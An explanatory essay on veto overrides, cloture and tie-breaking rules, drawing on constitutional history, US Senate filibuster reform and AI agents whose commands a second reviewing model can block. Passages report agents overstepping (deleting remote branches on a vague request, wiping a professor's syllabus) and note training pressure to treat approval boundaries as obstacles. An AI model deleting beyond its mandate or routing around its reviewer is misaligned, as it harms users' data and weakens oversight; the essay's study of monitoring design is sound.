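# Overruling a Reviewer's Veto: Override Thresholds, Cloture, Appeals and Tie-Breaking Votes

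## What is a veto, and what are the ways past it?

A veto is the power to stop an action that someone else wants to take. The word is Latin for "I forbid", and the practice goes back at least to the Roman Republic, where a single tribune, an official who protected the common people, could block a decree of the Senate. Today presidents veto bills, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can stop a resolution. In 2026 AI companies brought the same arrangement into software, where one model proposes a command and a second model checks it and may block it before it runs.

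The proposer is the person, body or AI model that puts an action forward. The reviewer examines the action and may object. An objection is a veto if it stops the action unless something overrules it, so advice that the proposer can ignore is not a veto. An override is a decision that lets the action go ahead despite the veto. Institutions appoint reviewers because proposers make mistakes, but reviewers make mistakes too, so whoever writes the rules has to decide how hard it should be to overrule a reviewer.

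### Absolute, qualified and suspensive vetoes

Most of the vocabulary of vetoes comes from constitutional law. Nothing can overrule an absolute veto. ConstitutionNet's *Absolute Veto* says the legislature cannot save a bill from one "even with complete consensus". The Security Council veto is absolute. According to Bulmer's *Presidential Veto Powers* (2017), a guide for constitution drafters, absolute vetoes on ordinary policy are rare in democracies, although Chile's 1833 constitution contained one and the president of Cyprus holds one over foreign affairs, defence and security.

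A qualified veto can be overridden by a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half. The share required is called the override threshold. It is most often two-thirds for presidential vetoes, though Poland requires three-fifths. In effect, a veto raises the majority a bill needs, which Bulmer likens to the president casting a large bloc of negative votes. In a 100-seat chamber, a bill normally passes with 51 votes, but a two-thirds override takes 67, so the veto adds 16 votes to the requirement.

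A suspensive veto only delays a law, but writers use the term for two arrangements. In ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto*, the majority that passed the law can override the veto by passing it again. Bulmer would call that a weak qualified veto, and reserves "suspensive" for a veto that holds for a fixed period. In Bulmer's example, Ecuador, nothing can override the president's veto for a year, but a two-thirds vote can do so afterwards, so the veto is suspensive for twelve months and then qualified. A veto that only delays can still lead to changes in a law. In 1993 Estonia's president, Lennart Meri, sent back a Law on Aliens that a simple majority could have passed again unchanged, and obtained amendments. According to Bulmer, a divided majority in such cases may use the pause to change its mind without losing face.

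### A blocked deletion

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, is asked to free space on a server that several teams share. The agent finds thousands of files that nobody has opened for two years and proposes a command to delete them all. A second model reviews the command and blocks it, stopping the task, because the instruction did not say whose files the agent could remove and deletion is permanent.

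Something similar has happened. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI company Anthropic's log of times its coding agent, Claude Code, overstepped. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning out-of-date lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. Anthropic's reviewing model, which the company calls a classifier, is designed to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

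In the server example, nobody yet knows whether the block is right. The files may be rubbish, or they may include another team's only copy of last year's accounts. Often the sensible response is to change the proposal, for instance by moving the files to an archive. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer blocked seven. Codex found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The question of overruling the reviewer arises when no safer path exists, or when the proposer thinks the reviewer is wrong.

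### Four ways past the block

A panel could vote on the deletion. Suppose it has five members, who may be people or models, and the rule requires two-thirds to approve. Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so the command runs if at least four members approve, even if their reasons differ. Panel size affects how strict this rule is, because with three members, two-thirds is only two votes, the same as a simple majority.

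Cloture, a vote to end debate, does less. It stops a reviewer from blocking a decision by prolonging the discussion. For example, the second model might never refuse the deletion but ask for another check each time the agent answers, so that the command never comes up for decision. Legislatures call this a filibuster. In Nebraska, ending one takes 33 of 49 senators, so 17 can hold up a bill indefinitely, according to MultiState, which follows US state legislatures. If the panel votes for cloture on the server question, it still has to approve or refuse the deletion by whatever majority it ordinarily uses. If the reviewer holds a true veto and has already cast it, ending the debate doesn't lift the veto, and the files stay.

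Escalation passes the dispute to someone with more authority. Here the server's administrator would read the command and the reviewer's objection, look at the files and decide. Deference is the legal term for how strongly she presumes that the first decision was right. With a great deal of deference she lifts the block only if it was plainly mistaken, and with none she judges the deletion from scratch. An appeal can begin on request or automatically. Claude Code, for example, stops and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a rule that can be called a denial limit. In Colombia, if the president rejects a bill as unconstitutional and the legislature approves it again, the Constitutional Court decides, and its ruling binds the president. In Codex, an appeal goes back to the same reviewing model. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can approve one blocked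 action for one retry, and the model takes that approval into account but can still refuse.

Finally, if the agent is for the deletion and the reviewer is against it, a third model could break the tie in seconds. But the reviewer could then no longer block an action alone, because its objection would be one vote in three and the agent's vote would count equally. One reason for concern, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate model for this reason. A tie-breaker between two reviewers doesn't raise this concern, since neither has a task to finish.

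| Route | Who decides | What it takes to lift the block | If nobody acts | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority override | A panel or legislature | Enough votes to reach the override threshold | The veto stands | The proposer and those who wanted the action |
| Cloture | The members taking part in the debate | Enough votes to end debate, then an ordinary decision on the action | The debate continues and the action waits | The proposer, and anyone whose business is next in the queue |
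| Appeal | A person, court or other body with more authority | An argument that the reviewer was wrong, stronger where deference is greater | The veto stands, unless the rules set a deadline | The proposer, and the person who must study the case |
| Tie-breaking vote | A third party | One vote in favour | The tie remains, and under most rules the action does not go ahead | The proposer, usually briefly |

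The entries on inaction assume that the reviewer has already objected. If the reviewer never answers, the rules vary. Argentina's constitution counts a bill as approved if the president does not return it within ten working days. In Benin, the president's silence counts as a veto. OpenAI takes a middle course in Codex, where the agent gets a message after the reviewing model times out that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. If Claude Code reaches its denial limit while running without a user, nobody can hear an appeal, so the program ends the run.

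Most of the delay falls on the proposer, but if the server fills up while the appeal waits, other teams' work fails too. Handing the review to a model was largely an attempt to spare people the waiting. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720, compared with three under the reviewing model. Each appeal to a person brings back a little of that burden.

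### False blocks and missed harms

A false block is a veto of a sound action. If the two-year-old files really were rubbish, the second model has wasted the team's time. A missed harm is a harmful action that went ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports one, in which a year of lecture notes also disappeared. Two rates describe how good a reviewer is. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions it blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions it blocks.

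Anthropic's figures for Claude Code clearly illustrate the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and letting harmful ones through. The reviewing model works as a small override procedure with two stages. A fast filter judges every action that reaches it and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reconsiders only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The second pair of figures is rough because the sample is small, but the direction is what one would expect.

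Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compare two rules for approving projects. Two people judge each project, and each approves it with probability *p*, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. If a project needs both approvals, each person has an absolute veto and the chance of acceptance is *p*². If one approval is enough, and the second person looks at whatever the first rejected, a single yes overrides a no and the chance is *p*(2 − *p*). If each person approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, requiring both approvals lets through 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad, while requiring only one lets through 96% of the good and 51% of the bad. Which rule is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of error is, and from these one can calculate a threshold for choosing between the rules.

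The multiplication assumes that the two people err independently, and two AI models with similar training may well not. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation can reduce both kinds of error at once by combining strict and loose stages. With enough stages it could in principle screen perfectly, but that much reviewing would be too expensive. Better information also helps. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, because Anthropic wanted to prevent hostile text in a file from swaying it. An administrator who can look up who owns the old files can correct false blocks without letting more harms through.

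### The pull of the status quo, and two ways to fail

A veto can prevent a change but cannot make the proposer do something better, so it favours leaving things as they are. The political scientist Tsebelis built a method of comparing governments by whose agreement each needs to depart from the status quo. Alexander Hamilton saw this bias as a merit. He conceded in *The Federalist 73* (1788) that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones, but argued that losing a few good laws was acceptable in a country that already changed its laws too often.

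How well that reasoning applies depends on what happens if nothing is done. It holds up well for the deletion, because the agent can still carry out a wrongly blocked deletion tomorrow, whereas a wrong deletion can't be undone unless someone kept a copy. It would hold up much less well if the agent were proposing to close a security hole on the same server, because wrongly blocking the fix would leave the server vulnerable.

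An override rule can fail by making the reviewer impossible to overrule. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could stop a bill, which also dissolved the session and cancelled everything it had passed. As members used this power more often, the legislature became paralysed. A threshold that nobody can reach may be little better. Bulmer regards many qualified vetoes as absolute in practice, and the US Congress overrode only 16 of 173 presidential vetoes between 1980 and 2012. People who cannot get past a reviewer also tend to go around it. Bulmer warns that over-strong checks invite bribery and coups, and Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who tire of the interruptions and switch to a mode with no approval boundary at all.

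The opposite failure is a reviewer whom everybody overrules. In the handful of US states where a simple majority can override the governor, MultiState calls the veto "largely symbolic", since the votes that passed the bill will usually suffice to pass it again. Claude Code's manual mode similarly blocks each risky command until the user overrides the block by clicking "approve". Users do so 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but they also became less attentive with repetition. They stopped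 about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

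## What happens when an override needs a supermajority?

Legislatures usually guard against both failures by requiring a supermajority to override a veto. The simple majority that passed a bill is then too small to override the veto, but a larger majority can still do so. Under the best-known such rule, in the US Constitution, a bill that the president has vetoed becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber of Congress vote for it again.

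### Why two-thirds

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 changed the override threshold twice. According to James Madison's notes of the Convention, in June they rejected an absolute veto, which Alexander Hamilton had supported, and chose two-thirds. In August they raised the threshold to three-quarters at the suggestion of Hugh Williamson of North Carolina. A month later Williamson asked them to lower it again because he had come to think that three-quarters "puts too much in the power of the President". Madison saw more danger in a veto that was too weak. The delegates voted to return to two-thirds by six states to four, with one state divided.

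The first Congress was to have 26 senators, so the delegates were arguing over whether an override should take 18 Senate votes or 20. The president would need nine senators to sustain a veto under the lower threshold and seven under the higher one.

In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton accepted that a veto would block a few good laws, but argued that without one the legislature could strip the president of powers one law at a time. He also explained why a qualified veto might protect the country better than the absolute one he had wanted at the Convention. A president might hesitate to reject a bill alone, but would more readily send one back if it failed only when more than a third of the legislators agreed with the objection. On this view, an override rule can make a reviewer more willing to object, because the reviewer no longer decides alone.

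### The record since 1789

The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* listed 2,597 presidential vetoes before Trump issued two more in December 2025, bringing the total to 2,599. Of these, 1,066 were pocket vetoes, in which the president leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned and can no longer take it back. Congress cannot override a pocket veto, so these vetoes don't show how the threshold affects overrides. Congress overrode 112 of the other 1,533, or 7.3%.

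The rate has been higher in modern times. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 38 overrides of 245 regular vetoes since 1961, or 15.5%. Including vetoes up to January 2026, the total is 39 of 268, or 14.6%. Override rates have varied widely between presidents under the same rule. Andrew Johnson, who faced a Congress full of opponents after the Civil War, had 15 of his 21 regular vetoes overridden. Grover Cleveland issued 304 regular vetoes in his first term, many of them against pensions for single individuals, and Congress overrode two. These rates leave out bills that Congress never passed because it expected a veto, so they are a poor measure of how much power the threshold gives a president.

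### Two unanimous bills

On December 29, 2025, Trump vetoed two bills that had passed Congress without recorded opposition. One would have reduced what communities in Colorado's Arkansas River valley must pay towards a water pipeline. The other would have added Osceola Camp, part of Everglades National Park, to land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. According to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*, the House passed both by voice vote in July, and in December the Senate passed one by voice vote and the other by unanimous consent. In his veto messages, Trump objected to the cost to taxpayers and, in the Florida case, to the tribe's resistance to his immigration policy. KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes* reported that Colorado Democrats saw the pipeline veto as retaliation for the jailing of Tina Peters, a former Colorado election official convicted of tampering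 with voting machines.

Both overrides failed in the House on January 8, 2026, which ended the matter without a Senate vote. NOTUS's *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump* reported that 35 Republicans voted to override on the Colorado bill and two dozen on the Florida bill. Democrats held about 213 seats, so an override needed more than 70 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted for it.

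The bills were the same as in July, but members now had to decide whether to override a president's veto, and Republicans would be opposing a president of their own party. Newsday reported that most Republicans chose to avoid an election-year fight over measures of little national significance. Their leaders also worked to hold the party together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026). The method of voting had also changed. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, but the Constitution requires the House to enter in its journal the name of everyone who votes for or against an override.

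A more charitable reading is that some members may have found the argument about cost persuasive, since the Constitution asks Congress to reconsider a vetoed bill in light of the president's objections. The original support may also have been weaker than it looked, because a voice vote shows only that nobody insisted on a count. We can't tell from the votes alone which explanation mattered most. Under all of them, support for a proposal is not the same as support for overruling its reviewer. Even if all five members of the panel in the server example had approved the deletion before the second model objected, the panel's designer could not count on four of them to vote to override the objection.

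### The override pivot

Political scientists use a simple model to work out how much a threshold protects a reviewer. The version here follows Keith Krehbiel's "pivotal politics" of 1998, which belongs to a family of models reviewed in Cameron and McCarty (2004), *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. A legislature has nine members, whose preferred policies lie at 1 through 9 on one scale, such as the size of a budget. Each member votes for whichever of two policies is closer to their own. The executive, who holds the veto, prefers 9. Five votes pass a bill, so the member at 5, the median, has to agree to any change, up or down.

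The executive vetoes every cut. The members keenest on cutting are at the low end, so an override that needs six votes must win over members 1 to 6. The member at 6, the least willing of these, is the override pivot. Suppose the current policy is 5.5. The member at 6 prefers it to anything lower, so no cut can survive a veto. No increase can pass either, because the median member, at 5, already finds 5.5 too high. Every policy between 5 and 6 is stuck for the same reasons, and Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval.

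If the current policy is 8, the legislature does better. The member at 6 is two steps from 8 but only one from 5, so that member votes to override and the policy moves to 5. If an override takes eight votes, the pivot moves to 8 and no policy between 5 and 8 can be changed. If it takes five, the pivot is the median, and the legislature can move any policy to 5 even if the executive objects.

| Votes needed to override | Position of the override pivot | Policies that nobody can change | Where a current policy of 8 ends up |
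|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Only 5 itself | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 to 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 to 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 to 8 | 8 |

When an override needs seven votes, the result is a compromise. The member at 7 is one step away from 8 and won't accept anything below 6, so the median member proposes 6.

The effect of the threshold depends on the positions of the members and the executive. If members 6, 7 and 8 all preferred 5.5, raising the requirement from six votes to eight would change nothing, because the pivot would be at 5.5 either way. An executive at 5.5 would sign a cut from 7 to 5, so the stuck range would end at 5.5 however many votes an override took. A high threshold therefore most helps a reviewer whose views are far from those of the body under review, and does not help one whose views lie between the median and the pivot.

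The model cannot explain the January 2026 vote. Its members care only about policy, so anyone who preferred the pipeline bill in July would still prefer it in January, and a bill passed unanimously could never fail. To explain the vote, we have to assume that members also lose something by opposing the president. Any sustained veto is somewhat puzzling in the model, since a legislature that knew everyone's preferences would not send the president a bill that could not survive a veto.

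### What the threshold is worth in state budgets

The model is hard to test on Congress because the threshold there has never changed. The American states are more useful because their thresholds differ. McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2018), in *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success*, count 37 states that require two-thirds to override a governor, seven that require three-fifths and six that require a simple majority. They compared governors' annual budget requests with what legislatures enacted for fiscal years 1987 to 2011.

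Budgets suit the question because every governor proposes one and every legislature must pass one. McGrath and colleagues measured the gap per resident between the proposed and enacted totals, ignoring its direction, so a gap of zero means the governor got exactly the sum requested. They compared states' gaps, controlling for the previous year's gap, the size of the request, the state's economy, whether the governor's party controlled the legislature, how professional the legislature was and whether the governor could strike out single items. They left out Alaska, Nebraska, Wyoming and Maryland, mostly because budgeting there works differently.

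In states with a supermajority threshold, the enacted budget was closer to the governor's request by $20 to $33 a person, in 2000 dollars. McGrath and colleagues calculate that a governor of Alabama, where a simple majority suffices, would come $96 million to $158 million closer to the requested budget under a supermajority rule. State budgets in the period ran at very roughly $1,300 to $1,800 a person, so the shift is one or two per cent of the total, but it is large compared with the usual gap between the requested and enacted budgets. Among three-fifths states, for example, that gap averaged $48 in the third of cases where the legislature's median and pivot were closest together and $83 in the third where they were furthest apart.

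Whether each step up in the threshold adds to a governor's power is much less certain. Governors in two-thirds states did better than those in simple-majority states by $19 to $34 a person, but in the main models three-fifths states differed little from simple-majority states. Estimates of the three-fifths advantage ranged from none to about $11, with margins of error larger than the estimates. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence on this point "suggestive, though not dispositive". They offer a plausible reason for the weak result, which is that the model predicts no effect for a governor who sits between the median and the pivot, and they had no measure of governors' views that allowed them to exclude these cases. When they looked only at states where the median and the pivot were close together, which leaves less room for a governor to be in between, the estimates grew, and in the narrowest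 group even the three-fifths rule showed a clear advantage.

A small gap need not mean that the governor won, because a governor who expects to lose might request only what the legislature would have passed anyway. McGrath and colleagues tried to remove this effect by predicting each request from the state's population and the governor's time in office, then using the prediction in place of the real request. The advantage remained, at $24 to $35. However, only population predicted requests, and the method works only if population affects the gap solely through the size of the request. That assumption is open to doubt, though they also found no sign that requests varied with the threshold as they would if governors were acting strategically.

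A deeper limit is that states seldom change their thresholds. The data cover more than a thousand state budgets, but the comparison with a simple majority rests on about half a dozen states, most of them in or near the South. McGrath and colleagues reply that these states are about average on most measures they could check and that the thresholds are much older than modern budgeting, but they concede that some states may have a tradition of strong or weak governors. Their error calculation treats each governor as a separate case, although the threshold belongs to the state, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The finding that supermajority thresholds help governors fits the theory and survives many checks, but the dollar figures deserve only modest confidence.

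A legislature could also respond to a high threshold by gathering more votes before it passes a bill. The same three political scientists looked for this in final-passage votes in state legislatures in 1999 and 2000. Among bills that passed with 75% of the vote or less, the average winning side was 64.6% in supermajority states and 63.8% in simple-majority states. When they included bills with up to 95% support, the average was higher in simple-majority states, at 80.2% compared with 79.2%. Both differences are statistically significant because the sample includes thousands of votes, but they are a percentage point or less and point in opposite directions. The averages don't account for which party held the governor's office, and a legislature that agrees with its governor has no reason to prepare for a veto. Still, the average contested bill in a supermajority state passed with less than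 two-thirds of the vote, so legislators there were not routinely building coalitions large enough to override a veto.

### Kentucky

Kentucky is one of six states where a simple majority can override the governor. The Kentucky Legislature's *Vetoed* (2026) lists 32 vetoes of whole bills and resolutions in the 2026 session, of which legislators overrode 30, or 94%. The vetoes of Senate Bill 70 and a Senate resolution stood. The list separately shows vetoes of individual budget items in seven other bills. Compared with the 7.3% override rate in Congress, Kentucky's rate makes the threshold appear to be the only factor that matters.

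Comparing Kentucky's override rate with Washington's mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of party strength. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, is a Democrat, and Republicans held 80 of the 100 seats in the state's House and more than 30 of the 38 in its Senate. If they voted together, they could have overridden him under a two-thirds rule as well, which would have taken 67 votes in the House and 26 in the Senate. In Washington, the president's own party held the House, so an override needed some of its members to vote against him.

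Separating them would require knowing how many of the 30 overrides passed with more than half but less than two-thirds of the votes, since only those depended on Kentucky's rule. The legislature's list does not give the vote counts. The budget study avoids part of the problem by accounting for party control, which it found had no consistent relation to how close governors came to their requests. That may be true only of budgets, because both sides have to settle or risk shutting down the state government, whereas an ordinary bill can just die.

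Vetoes also happen when one party controls both chambers and the governorship. According to MultiState, six of the ten states with the highest veto rates in the 2025–2026 sessions had such one-party control. The top two were Colorado and California, where Democratic governors vetoed bills from Democratic legislators. An override in such a state requires some legislators to vote against an executive of their own party, which most House Republicans declined to do in January.

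### Debian's technical committee

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, also requires a supermajority for an override, though it has no political parties. Each piece of software in the system has a maintainer, a developer who decides what goes into that package. A maintainer's refusal of a proposed change works as a veto. Debian's constitution lets a technical committee of up to eight people overrule a developer, but only by a majority of three to one. If all eight vote for or against, six votes to two is enough, but not five to three. Abstentions do not count, so three votes to one is also enough.

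This threshold is three-quarters, the share that the delegates of 1787 tried for a month and gave up. It is easier to defend here because the maintainer usually knows the package better than the committee does, so a narrow committee majority is weak evidence that the maintainer is wrong. The committee can settle most other questions, and give advice, by a simple majority. Five of eight members can therefore tell a maintainer publicly that the refusal was a mistake, but they can't overturn it.

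Debian's constitution also says that the committee should step in only after attempts to reach agreement have failed, and that even then nobody has to do work against their will. A maintainer who loses six to two must not obstruct the change, but someone else may have to write it. The developers as a whole can overrule the committee by a two-to-one majority.

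## How does a vote to end debate differ from an override, and should objections expire?

An override settles a dispute, whereas cloture only ends the delay. US senators who hold up a bill have no formal veto, but debate on most questions has no time limit, so the Senate can't vote while any senator still wants to speak.

### Cloture in the US Senate

The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2017) describes how the Senate votes to end debate on a bill. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the clerk reads it out. The Senate votes on the motion on its second day in session after the filing, so a motion filed on Monday normally comes to a vote on Wednesday. It succeeds if three-fifths of all senators support it, which means 60 votes when no seat is vacant. The Senate can then spend up to 30 more hours on the bill, including time for roll calls, and senators can propose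 only amendments that bear directly on the bill and were submitted in writing before the cloture vote. A simple majority can then pass the bill.

Opponents can force more than one cloture vote on the same bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, senators can usually filibuster the motion to take up a bill and then the bill itself. A long amendment may need its own cloture vote. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists all three votes for a housing bill in early 2026. Senators voted to end debate by 84 to 6 on taking up the bill, 89 to 9 on an amendment and 82 to 11 on the bill itself. The last vote came 13 days after the first motion, although opponents never had more than 11 votes.

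A successful cloture vote ends debate without settling whether the objectors were right. A senator can vote to end debate and then vote against the bill, so if 60 senators support cloture but only 45 support the bill, the objectors win. Still, opponents who expect to lose the final vote have a strong reason to prevent it, so the cloture vote often decides whether the bill passes. On March 25, 2026, a Senate motion to end debate on whether to take up funding for the Department of Homeland Security failed because it received 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, with 46 senators opposed.

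The majority has one way to end a debate with 51 votes, which is to "table" the bill or amendment, but that kills it, so ending debate in order to pass something takes 60 votes.

Krehbiel's model, with its nine legislators at positions 1 through 9 and an executive at 9, can include a filibuster. Suppose ending debate takes six votes. Without a filibuster, the five members at 5 and above could raise any policy below 5, and the executive would sign the increase. With a filibuster, they also need the member at 4. If the current policy is 4.5, that member prefers it to 5, and the increase fails. The stuck range, which ran from 5 to 6 with an override threshold of six, now runs from 4 to 6. A filibuster can block change in either direction, while the executive's veto blocks only changes the executive dislikes.

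### How blocking became cheap

Until 1806 the Senate's rules let a simple majority end debate. The Senate then dropped that rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Filibuster and reconciliation in the United States Congress*, and for the next 111 years no vote could end a debate. In 1917, after a group of senators had held up a plan to arm American ships, the Senate allowed two-thirds of those present and voting to end debate. It raised the requirement to two-thirds of all senators in 1949, returned to two-thirds of those voting in 1959, and settled on three-fifths of all senators in 1975.

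The 1975 reform cut the number of votes needed for cloture from 67 to 60 when all senators vote, but it made blocking easier when fewer than 90 vote, because the old rule required only two-thirds of those voting. An opponent's absence used to reduce the number of votes needed, but now it has the same effect as a no vote.

A larger change was in how much work it took to object. A senator who filibusters by speaking must stay standing, talk almost continuously and not hand the floor to an ally, though an ally can give the speaker some rest by asking a very long question. In 1957 Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke for 24 hours and 18 minutes against a civil rights bill, which passed anyway. During such a speech the Senate could do little else, so objectors delayed their own bills as well as everyone else's.

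In 1972, under majority leader Mike Mansfield, the Senate adopted a "two-track" system, which let it carry on with other business while a filibustered bill waited. This protected the rest of the agenda, but it also made objecting much easier, because senators no longer have to hold the floor. They can signal that they would block a bill, and a majority leader with little floor time will often leave it off the schedule unless 60 votes to end debate seem likely.

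The U.S. Senate's *Senate Action on Cloture Motions* gives the official counts for each two-year Congress through 2012, added up here by decade.

| Years | Cloture motions filed | Times the Senate ended debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–1960 | 30 | 4 |
| 1961–1970 | 28 | 4 |
| 1971–1980 | 160 | 44 |
| 1981–1990 | 205 | 54 |
| 1991–2000 | 362 | 92 |
| 2001–2010 | 477 | 204 |
| 2011–2012 | 115 | 41 |

A later edition of the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists 336 motions filed in 2021 and 2022, slightly more than senators filed in the rule's first 70 years.

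These numbers are a poor count of filibusters. Leaders now routinely file cloture motions to manage the schedule, and most motions concern nominations, for which a simple majority has been enough since the changes described below. The National Law Review counted 154 cloture votes in 2021, of which only 20 needed 60 votes. The figures also leave out every bill that a leader never brought up. Motions rose more than fivefold in the 1970s, which suggests that the two-track system mattered, but they doubled again between 2005–2006 and 2007–2008 with no new threshold. Easy blocking made the later surge possible, and sharper conflict between the parties probably explains much of it.

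### A threshold that a simple majority can reinterpret

On paper, the cloture rule is harder to change than any law, because ending debate on a proposal to amend the Senate's rules takes two-thirds of those voting, or 67 votes if everyone votes. Senators with only 51 votes for a lower threshold therefore can't bring it to a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975* calls this a "Catch-22".

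A majority can escape the trap by reinterpreting the rule without changing its words. If a senator appeals the presiding officer's reading of a rule, a simple majority decides the appeal, and the result becomes a precedent for later rulings. Reformers tried this in 1969. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress*, Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who was presiding, ruled that a vote of 51 to 47 had ended debate on a reform. The leaders of both parties opposed the ruling and persuaded six senators to switch sides, and the Senate overturned it by 53 to 45.

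Democrats succeeded in 2013 by reversing the manoeuvre. The presiding officer ruled, correctly, that ending debate on a nomination took 60 votes, and 52 senators voted to overturn the ruling. After that, a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. In 2017 Republicans, who now held the majority, did the same for Supreme Court nominations, again with 52 votes. Senators call this the "nuclear option" because they expected the losing side to retaliate by obstructing everything else.

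The most recent case shows how quickly it works. On September 11, 2025, Republicans wanted to end debate on a resolution that would let the Senate consider 48 nominees as a group. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes what they did:

1. The cloture vote failed, with 52 in favour and 47 against, because it needed 60.
2. The Senate agreed to reconsider the failed vote. This created a situation in which nobody could debate an appeal at length, so opponents could not filibuster the rule change.
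3. A senator raised a point of order that a simple majority was enough, and the presiding officer ruled against it.
4. A majority voted down the presiding officer's ruling.
5. The Senate voted again on the same motion. It succeeded, with 53 in favour and 43 against.

The rule's text still required three-fifths. Six days later the Senate repeated the steps for the group of nominees itself. Cloture failed by 51 to 48, then succeeded by 52 to 47 on the same day.

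A threshold is only as strong as the rule for changing it. The five-member panel in the server example needs four votes to lift a block, but if three members can decide what "two-thirds" means, three votes are enough. The two-thirds needed to override a president's veto is much safer because it is in the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states to amend.

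The 60-vote requirement for legislation has survived because enough senators in each majority have wanted to keep it. In 2017, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter asking their leaders to preserve it. President Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republicans to abolish it so that they could pass the SAVE America Act, an elections bill, but the majority leader, John Thune, never had the votes to do so. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported Senator Kevin Cramer's estimate that 25 or 30 Republicans opposed abolition but did not want to say so publicly.

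### The position in December 2026

In the November 2026 elections Democrats won control of the Senate, and from January 3, 2027, they will hold 56 of its 100 seats. They need 51 votes to reinterpret the cloture rule, because Vice President Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. They need 60 to end debate on a bill under the present rule, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. They need 67 to override a veto by Trump, who stays in office until January 2029, so at least eleven Republicans would have to join them.

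Democrats can therefore change the rule only if no more than five of them refuse. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four caucus members who have publicly opposed outright abolition: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Two more opponents would be enough to block it. Abolition would also achieve little at first, since bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

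Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, disagrees about the timing, arguing that a Democratic Senate facing a Republican president is the right setting for a change. The argument has some merit. A majority that can't yet use its new power has less to gain from the change, so the change looks less like an attempt to pass a particular law. Trump would also have to publicly sign or veto any bills that reached him, whereas a filibuster stops bills before a president has to take a position.

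The case against the filibuster rests on majority rule. Hamilton, who wanted the president to have a veto, warned in *The Federalist 22* that supermajority requirements tend "to subject the sense of the greater number to that of the lesser". Reformers add that a minority can threaten delay to extract concessions on bills that most voters support. Defenders reply that the 60-vote threshold forces the majority to negotiate and keeps laws from swinging back and forth with each election. Some in the Senate call abolition a "double-edged sword", according to Mathis (2026) in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, has written that the next majority would destroy the agenda of any party that ended the filibuster.

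The record since 2013 partly supports that warning. Democrats lowered the threshold for most nominees and then lost the Senate, and Republicans used the same method to put Neil Gorsuch on the Supreme Court. Senators' changes of mind also suggest that the argument depends a good deal on who is in power. Fetterman campaigned against the filibuster in 2022 and defended it in 2026, when Republicans held the majority. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, signed the 2017 letter and in 2026 led the campaign to end the filibuster.

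Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, wants to keep the filibuster but make it harder to sustain. Under the "talking filibuster" he favours, a minority could hold up the Senate for weeks, but only by speaking on the floor without a break, according to Semafor's *Why Democrats’ purest filibuster reformer is playing the long game*. Merkley says a reform is legitimate only if it would also work for its supporters when they are in the minority. The advantage is that senators would presumably save their strength for the bills they hate most, so an objection would show how much they care, whereas today a mild objection blocks a bill as effectively as a passionate one.

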